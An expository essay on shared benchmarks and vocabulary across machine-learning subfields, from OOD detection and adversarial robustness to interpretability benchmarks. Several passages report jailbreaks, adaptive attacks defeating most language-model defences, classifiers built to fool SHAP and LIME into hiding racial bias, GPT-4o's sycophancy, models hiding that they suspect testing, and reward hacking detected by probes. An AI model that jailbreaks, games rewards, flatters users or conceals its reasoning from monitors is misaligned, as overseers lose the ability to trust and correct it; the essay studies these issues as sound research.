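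The exchange was less complete in the other direction because the anomaly benchmark, which shows factory products with and without defects, has no class labels. Methods that start from a classifier therefore could not run on it. This confirmed one of the real differences in the framework.

A shared benchmark can spread mistaken conclusions. Each method ran only once, and the first version of *OpenOOD* used data that could be misleading. Outlier exposure, a method that trains on extra unfamiliar images, scored 76.4% on the test images similar to CIFAR-10, well below the simple baseline, and *OpenOOD* concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. But some of the extra images contained familiar objects. Version 1.5 replaced them with images from 597 categories selected to overlap with neither the familiar nor the test classes, and the same method scored 94.8%, the best result on that test. Version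 1.5 also found that outlier exposure helped mainly when the training outliers resembled those in the test.

Version 1.5 tested about 40 methods, many of them on the full ImageNet collection, and found no overall winner. ASH, which removes some activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, scored 95.7% on the ImageNet test with very different images, compared with 85.2% for the baseline, which uses the highest probability. On the CIFAR-10 test with similar images, ASH scored 75.3% and the baseline 88.0%. Someone who read only the ImageNet results might choose a method that does much worse than the baseline on another task.

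A harder test added familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a dog in a blurry photograph, which a detector should still accept. In ImageNet, adding such photographs to the familiar set lowered most detectors' scores on similar images by more than 10 points. The baseline's score fell from 76.0% to 60.8% because it often treated a change in style as a new kind of object.

This harder common test made some methods for coping with shifts useful to research on detecting them. Some of the data augmentations in version 1.5 came from work on keeping classifiers accurate under changes in appearance. They also improved detection in many cases, although nobody had designed them for it. One, AugMix, raised ASH's score on similar ImageNet images from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best in the comparison without blurred or restyled photographs.

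### What happened to the separate names

Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings in more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition, and found little consistency even after the first version of the benchmark came out. Some researchers had also tuned their methods on the unfamiliar test images, which makes their scores too high.

Use of the software has since grown. In June 2026 it supported more than 60 methods, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's page, although the latest numbered release was still version 1.5 from 2023. *What Remains OOD?* (October 2026) cites OpenOOD as the benchmark that brings the settings and methods together.

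In research on vision-language models, the term "open-set recognition" faded after its tests merged with those for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted papers in leading venues that used models trained on both images and text. By June 2024 there were 13 on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition. OOD researchers had by then adopted the open-set practice of splitting one dataset into familiar and unfamiliar classes, and Miyai and colleagues conclude that the boundary between the two areas had effectively disappeared.

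The count covers only one family of models, and some of the researchers who made it had proposed the original framework, so they had an interest in seeing the fields unite. The sequence is still informative, because researchers adopted the test first and then stopped needing the second name. Some researchers still use "open-set", but now for a different problem, in which a model has to generalize to new settings.

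"Out-of-distribution" also used to mean something different: an input unlike the training data. CLIP, the model in most of these papers, learned from so many images that this definition no longer works well. Researchers now give CLIP a list of classes and call an image out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of them. A photograph of a cat is out-of-distribution for a list of dog breeds, even if CLIP trained on millions of cat photographs.

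### Knowing when a model is wrong

A related group of methods is meant to flag predictions that are probably mistaken, so that a person can check them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) identify four fields with this stated goal: misclassification detection, selective classification, uncertainty quantification and OOD detection. Each had its own measures and baselines. ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a confidence estimator by Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor were very similar, yet nobody had compared them.

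Jaeger and colleagues borrowed their measure from selective classification, where it had been a by-product that few researchers used. It starts by ranking predictions from most to least confident. It then takes the error rate among the predictions a system would keep, averaged over every possible cut-off. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions and one is wrong:

- If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates for keeping one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4. The average is 0.06.
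- If the wrong one has the highest confidence, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The average is 0.52.

The measure also accounts for how few mistakes a classifier makes, which some older measures ignored. ConfidNet had appeared better than a simple baseline on CIFAR-100 because it ranked its own classifier's errors well. But the baseline's classifier made fewer errors, and on the new measure the baseline scored 67.0 to ConfidNet's 72.7 (multiplied by 1,000, with lower scores better).

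That baseline was a variant of the highest probability that runs the network 50 times with different units switched off and averages the results. The vocabulary differed even here, with Jaeger and colleagues calling the highest probability "maximum softmax response" and OpenOOD calling it "maximum softmax probability".

No specialized method beat these baselines across the full range of realistic failures. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the plain baseline scored 69.5 and its variant 65.9 (lower is better), while the three similar methods scored between 88.8 and 144. Some of them had the best score on individual tests, and ConfidNet scored 132 on tissue images from a new hospital, compared with 143 for the baseline. OOD methods scored best mainly when the inputs had nothing to do with the classifier's task, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles.

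Rounding had also put the baseline at an unfair disadvantage. An accurate network often gives probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit precision reduced the baseline's ranking score from 94.9% to 85.9%. Rounding may explain part of the apparent advantage of some earlier methods.

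A common benchmark helps only if it measures what its users need. OpenOOD's results look more favourable to specialized methods partly because it tests whether they detect unusual inputs, rather than whether they detect a classifier's mistakes. If a classifier correctly labels an ape of a species missing from its training data, a detector of unusual inputs may earn credit for rejecting the image, but a detector of mistakes should keep it. Jaeger and colleagues object that many OOD papers state the goal of detecting mistakes and then test for unusual inputs instead.

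### Ordinary training in new settings

Researchers in domain generalization had already given the same warning. They train a model in several settings and test it in another. For example, they might train it on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test whether it recognizes objects in sketches. They designed many methods to make the model rely on features that stay the same across settings.

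Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that papers differed in their datasets, networks and rules for tuning, so their scores were hard to compare. They built DomainBed, software that gave every method the same tuning effort on seven datasets. The baseline was ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, which pools the examples from all settings and minimizes the average loss:

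average loss = (1 ÷ n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that, with careful tuning, none of the specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the final model. Without one, researchers can train many versions and report the one that does best in the test setting, which a real user could not do.

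In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. One task is finding tumours in tissue images from a hospital not represented in the model's training data. Another is identifying animals in photos from new cameras. Models did substantially worse in the new settings, and existing methods for handling shifts did not close the gap.

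DomainBed and WILDS gave researchers a reason to include a well-tuned baseline before recommending anything more complicated. Researchers also reused the data more widely than the methods. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, used the tissue and wildlife images from WILDS to test whether models' confidence scores identify their errors, although the datasets were not built for that purpose.

Differences in vocabulary do little to explain why this warning was needed. Domain generalization researchers already shared a name for their problem and read each other's papers, but they had tested new methods under more favourable conditions than old ones. This can happen in any subfield, even one that uses its terms consistently.

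### Agreeing on what an attacker may do

Adversarial robustness shows how a precise definition and a common test can depend on each other. Early teams each chose their own threat model, but the usual one for CIFAR-10 came to allow an attacker to change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. If δ is the change to the image, then |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change.

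Even with this definition, a team could report a high score by testing its defence weakly. The allowed changes are too numerous to check one by one, so failing to find a harmful one does not prove that none exists. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran a stronger, standard set of tests on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

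RobustBench, a public leaderboard by Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, built on these tests later that year. It sets the threat model, applies the same tests to each defence and makes many of the defended models available to download. This let researchers see which ideas had produced real progress and start from the best existing models. The definition specified what to measure, but researchers also needed a strong shared test to expose the inflated scores.

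The agreement covers only a narrow kind of robustness. A model that withstands tiny changes to pixels may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or photographs the object in fog. A user who assumes "robust" covers all of these could trust a high leaderboard ranking too much.

### NIST's common vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations with a glossary, in March 2025. It separates attacks on predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative systems, such as chatbots. It then classifies the attacks by the stage of the system's life they affect and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Trojans, for example, are classed as "poisoning", or tampering with training. The report also describes the limits of known mitigations.

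This vocabulary has stronger institutional backing than the 2012 terms for dataset shift. Companies and government agencies have long used NIST's definitions in their own policies, and people from government, academia and industry wrote this taxonomy. A security team could use it to tell a supplier exactly which threats a product must withstand, without first learning the terminology of several research communities.

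The taxonomy is less than two years old, and there is little evidence so far that it has helped a defence or a warning pass from one research group to another. Good evidence would be a security team finding a relevant paper through NIST's terms, or two companies using them to compare the same risk. As with dataset shift, many researchers will probably adopt the terms while others keep older ones.

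### What reached language-model safety

Language model researchers have adopted much of this way of testing. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. JailbreakBench (2024) has a defined threat model, a fixed set of behaviours to test, common scoring rules and a leaderboard, much like RobustBench. Five of RobustBench's eight authors also worked on JailbreakBench, so the approach probably spread through them and did not depend on anyone finding it under a new name.

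The definition of a failure was harder to transfer from vision to language models. A computer can count an image classifier's mistakes by checking its answers against the correct labels, but deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement. Two benchmarks with different criteria for harm can give the same defence different scores. Language-model researchers therefore need to agree on what counts as a failure before a leaderboard can standardise comparisons between defences, as RobustBench did for vision.

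The warning about weak tests has passed less reliably between subfields. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when the team adapted its attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them. Carlini had helped to expose the same problem in defences for image classifiers years earlier. Papers in both areas used the term "adaptive attack", but many teams still tested their defences against attackers who did not adapt.

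## Interpretability research: shared libraries and benchmarks

Interpretability researchers also share software, standard examples and benchmarks. However, they rarely know the correct explanation of what a model did, so their benchmarks have less to score against than robustness benchmarks do. SHAP, an attribution method that came with its own software, has spread widely across the sciences, but warnings about it have spread less. Benchmarks have lowered many researchers' opinion of sparse autoencoders, though the need to monitor current models seems to have changed what the large laboratories work on more than benchmarks have.

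### SHAP, a theory with a library

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper showed that six existing methods, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature. Its proof that only Shapley values have certain desirable properties gave people a reason to prefer the paper's own method, SHAP, and a free software library let them try it.

The library also made the method practical to compute. The Shapley formula covers every possible set of features, and a model with 30 features has about a billion such sets. The software can estimate the scores from a sample of them. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues added a fast, exact calculation for models built from decision trees, which are popular for tables of patient or customer records. The same year, they used SHAP in a system that warned anaesthetists of low blood oxygen during surgery and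 showed which of the patient's readings had raised the risk.

Tens of thousands of papers have cited the 2017 paper, many of them from medicine, finance and the natural sciences. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) count SHAP and LIME as especially influential among methods that work on any model. SHAP is close to what Fujimura called a standardized package, and it spread as quickly as her account of cancer research would suggest. Differences in vocabulary did little to slow it, since a cardiologist can install the library and read its charts without knowing the word "attribution".

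The objections concern what the scores mean. Suppose two models each predict a patient's risk by adding up separate effects, including that of blood pressure. The patient's pressure is 150, and the reference value is 120.

| Blood pressure | Points of risk, model A | Points of risk, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (reference) | 20 | 20 |
| 145 | 28 | 33 |
| 150 (patient) | 30 | 30 |

SHAP gives blood pressure a score of 30 − 20 = 10 in both models. But if the patient's pressure fell to 145, the predicted risk would fall by 2 points in model A and rise by 3 in model B. A doctor therefore can't infer from the positive score that lower pressure would reduce the predicted risk.

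In 2022 Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in its input. Changing the input and running the model again is often simpler.

Related inputs cause another problem. If a table lists each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, one model might use only the first column and another only the second. Their predictions would be identical, but SHAP could give all the credit to a different column in each. Sawant and Krejčí report that equally accurate models of the same data can produce substantially different feature rankings, and that researchers have proposed extra measures to check the rankings' stability.

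In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that people can exploit LIME and SHAP to hide discrimination. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records, yet the two methods often attributed the decisions to harmless features. Both methods test a model on artificial combinations of features, which the classifiers could recognize and treat differently. In a study the same year, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted SHAP and another tool too much, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

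SHAP has transferred to other communities, but whether that is a success depends on what they use it for. It can help an engineer notice that a model relies on a hospital's identification number, but it is a poor guide to which treatment would help a patient. Fujimura's cancer researchers used their theory to decide which experiments were worth doing. SHAP's users can rely on its theory for a fair division of credit, but not for deciding whether a division of credit answers their question.

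### TransformerLens and a sentence about Mary and John

Standard machine learning software is designed for training models, which makes it awkward for studying their internals. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens to solve this problem. The library lets a researcher save a language model's activations and change, remove or replace any of them as the model runs. Sawant and Krejčí add that it reduces the need for large computers.

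TransformerLens also standardizes some vocabulary. The original code for GPT-2 and Llama uses different names for corresponding parts, while TransformerLens uses one naming scheme for all the models it supports. Researchers must use these names for their code to run, which gives them more reason to learn the scheme than a glossary would. But some researchers use other libraries, such as pyvene, which was developed for similar experiments by researchers at Stanford, many of them from NLP.

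Mechanistic researchers also share a favourite example, a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". In a 2022 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, uses to do this. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

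*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) calls this one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability. Different groups have used it for different purposes, much as the trappers and biologists did with Grinnell's specimens. Some test whether an automatic search can find the known circuit again. Mueller and colleagues examined four of the circuit's heads, which carry information about which name is repeated and where it appears. They found that three mainly matched the position and the fourth mainly matched the name.

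The task is also loosely defined, as Star and Griesemer expected boundary objects to be. To find a circuit, researchers compare the sentence with an altered version. If they replace a name with a random one, they study how the model chooses Mary over a random person rather than how it produces "Mary" in the first place. Two teams could therefore find different circuits for "the indirect object task" without either making a mistake.

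A shared example can also make a field too narrow. GPT-2 small gets 92% of these sentences right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. A method that works well on the familiar example may fail on tasks that need a more capable model.

### AxBench: probes, autoencoders and a simple request

Researchers can try to make a language model write about the Golden Gate Bridge by asking it in plain English or by changing its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches, along with methods for detecting whether a text contains a given concept. Most of the team were at Stanford, including well-known NLP researchers such as Christopher Manning and Dan Jurafsky.

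AxBench covered two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Language models wrote 144 training texts for each concept, half containing the concept and half not, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts were traps that used a related word in another sense, such as a text about a river bank for the concept of banking.

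As in OpenOOD, the detection score is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, here a text with the concept and one without, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency:

overall score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

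An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points in the three categories scores 3 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5 overall. An answer with no points in any one category scores 0 overall, so an answer that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the question scores 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
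| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |
| Gradient times input | 0.246 | not tested |

Prompting scored highest at steering. Three finetuning methods, not shown in the table, came next with scores from 0.615 to 0.741. One of them, LoReFT, also works by changing activations. ReFT-r1, which the team developed, was the best of the methods that push activations along a single direction. It learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means and the linear probe were about equally good at detection, but difference in means was much better at steering. This agrees with the neuroimaging researchers' warning about classifier weights.

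Sparse autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. Using labelled texts to choose the feature fixed most of the detection problem but none of the steering problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions of the features explain part of the result.

The gradient methods are normally used to divide a classifier's output among the words of a text. The benchmark instead used the resulting scores to judge whether a concept was present at all, so the methods' low results are weak evidence of how well they do their usual task.

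### MIB: circuits and variables

MIB (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) tests whether methods can find the parts of a model that matter for a task. Mueller and colleagues chose two familiar tasks, identifying indirect objects and doing arithmetic, and two that mechanistic researchers had barely studied: answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. They kept some test data private to make it harder to tune a method to the answers.

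The first half of the benchmark concerns circuits. Each method ranks the connections inside a model by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on, and replaces everything else with activations from an altered prompt. It then calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing kept) ÷ (full model − nothing kept)

where each quantity is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. If the preference is 4 for the full model, −2 with nothing kept and 2.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75.

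Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted circuits that helped the model do well, and others wanted circuits that behaved like the whole model, including its mistakes. Building a benchmark forced Mueller and colleagues to separate the two meanings, and they gave each its own formula and name.

On the measure of how closely a circuit's behavior matches the whole model's, 0 is a perfect score. On the indirect object task in a small Qwen model, random circuits scored 0.72 and attribution patching scored 0.15. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, the correction by Hanna and colleagues, scored 0.02. Surprisingly, exact activation patching did worse than both, at 0.49, although attribution patching is meant to approximate it. The team ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow. It also tests one connection at a time, so it can miss connections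 that matter only together.

The other half concerns variables, the intermediate quantities a model might compute. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying the one. If a researcher has found where it stores the carry, copying that part from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such tests that come out as expected. These are the results for Gemma 2, averaged over its layers:

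| What the researcher changes | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer | Carrying the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with distributed alignment search | 75 | 77 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 | 33 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 51 | 32 |
| All the activations in one place | 48 | 44 | 29 |

Distributed alignment search did best overall. This did not surprise Mueller and colleagues, because the method learns its directions from examples of the variable it is meant to find. It is more striking that sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, because researchers built sparse autoencoders to replace neurons with something easier to interpret.

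The two winning methods drew on work from several communities. The best circuit method combined integrated gradients from explainable AI with attribution patching from mechanistic interpretability, and NLP researchers were among those who combined them. The other winner, distributed alignment search, came from the Stanford group that works on causal abstraction. Some inventors of each method also helped write the benchmark, so they may have chosen tests that suited their own idea of a good explanation.

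### Who took part, and what changed

NLP researchers adopted the benchmark within months. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on it at the main NLP interpretability workshop, where four teams entered ten methods. Averaging the scores of several circuit methods worked well, and one team's extension of distributed alignment search raised the score for locating a city's continent in a Llama model from 75 to 84. These gains are useful, and the contest shows that the two communities now accept some common tests. With only four teams, it is weaker evidence that a shared score is drawing in outsiders, as happened with ImageNet.

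Opinion of sparse autoencoders began to change around the time of these benchmarks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported that autoencoders had done worse than ordinary probes at spotting harmful requests, and gave them lower priority. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole mechanisms to solving specific safety problems. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends tasks that researchers can test on current models. The team had disappointing results of its own, so AxBench may have reinforced the decision without causing it.

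Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defended autoencoders by the benchmark's own standard. They matched features to tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, so a feature active in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. With these labels, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with less computation, but still not as well as prompting. This comparison favors autoencoders more than the original did, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and tags, while AxBench set the concepts in advance.

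Jørgensen and Hansen also use an older result from neuroimaging. They describe an autoencoder as a set of probes without known labels, and cite the paper by Haufe and colleagues to explain why they steer with the decoder rather than the encoder.

Some researchers have also returned to using plain neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

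Benchmarks from 2026 set harder tasks. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier tests mostly checked one property of one answer. They test, for example, whether steering can shorten a model's reasoning without making its answer wrong, and whether an agent makes good decisions about when to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With the model Qwen3-8B, one steering method made the right first decision more often than prompting (42% against 40.5%) but succeeded less often in the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%), so a test of the first decision alone would have wrongly favoured steering.

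Prompting again beat every steering method at getting models to follow instructions, in all three models that Cai and colleagues compared. Jørgensen and Hansen find this kind of comparison somewhat unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions. But the comparison is fair for someone who only wants a model to write in lower case. Steering could still be useful where instructions fail, such as when a user is trying to get a model to act against its safety training.

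### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Critics say such benchmarks can reward the wrong thing, because nobody knows the true explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct list of features to compare an autoencoder's features with. In their tests, counting words, which uses no information from inside the model, scored 0.914 at detection, well above the standard autoencoder. A high detection score may therefore mean only that a method has detected the words that language models tend to use when asked to write about a concept.

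Low scores on MIB are also ambiguous. Every method did poorly at finding where Gemma carries the one in addition, but the scores don't show whether the methods failed or Gemma adds numbers in some other way and has no carrying step to find.

A method can also score highly by creating the variable it was supposed to find. One entry in the BlackboxNLP contest used a small neural network to transform the activations before looking for a variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any feature, including ones the model does not have, and compare this with probes that memorize their task. People who knew both literatures quickly applied the NLP researchers' old warning about probes to a mechanistic benchmark. A simpler version of the method did about as well, which is somewhat reassuring, but the organizers still want more checks.

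One remedy is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the indirect object task with a circuit they had specified, then measured how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest. One version of attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81, while exact activation patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random choices. The methods that did best on real models therefore did fairly well here too. But researchers can build such models only for simple tasks, and a circuit they design may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training.

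Interpretability benchmarks are scored automatically, as in Donoho's common tasks, but the scores measure proxies for whether an explanation is true, such as whether a circuit preserves behaviour or whether a steered model's answer mentions the intended topic, such as a bridge. The shared tests have been most convincing when a method did worse than a very simple baseline, because that result is worrying even without a complete theory of explanation.

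### What the laboratories use now

In August 2025 Potts, an author of AxBench, wrote that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and its developers fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knew, neither step had required finding a circuit.

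*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. With this tool, the researchers found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

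Probes also have practical uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect models cheating on tasks in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Two of the post's co-authors, Atticus Geiger and Thomas Fel, now work at Goodfire but come from once-separate literatures, Geiger from causal abstraction and Fel from concept extraction in vision.

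Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to concentrate on breaking networks into parts and working out how the parts interact, but it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Tools that translate activations into text now feed monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

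Lindsey's main reasons for the change include the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, but not benchmark scores. This fits Galison's account better than it fits the history of ImageNet. Researchers with different methods still disagree about what a full explanation of a model would be, but they are cooperating on an urgent job, as the physicists and engineers did on radar.

### New names for reading activations

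Work on translating activations into text goes by several names. Besides natural language autoencoders, Anthropic has "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about their own activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) uses "verbalization methods" for techniques that give one model's activations to another language model and ask it about them. A search for one of these names could miss work published under the others.

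Some interpretability methods differ in more than name. An oracle answers a particular question, while a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words for the concepts a model represents at a given layer. A researcher who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested might try all three, but would have to check their outputs in different ways.

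"Verbalize" is also acquiring two meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the part of their tool that writes descriptions an "activation verbalizer", but they also call a model's belief "unverbalized" when the model does not state it. A belief can therefore count as unverbalized even after the verbalizer has put it into words.

Older methods are still being added to these new tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved J-lens that uses a correction from another variant, the R-lens. The correction uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method from explainable AI. Readers can trace the method to the earlier literature because it kept its original name, even though the lenses have new ones.
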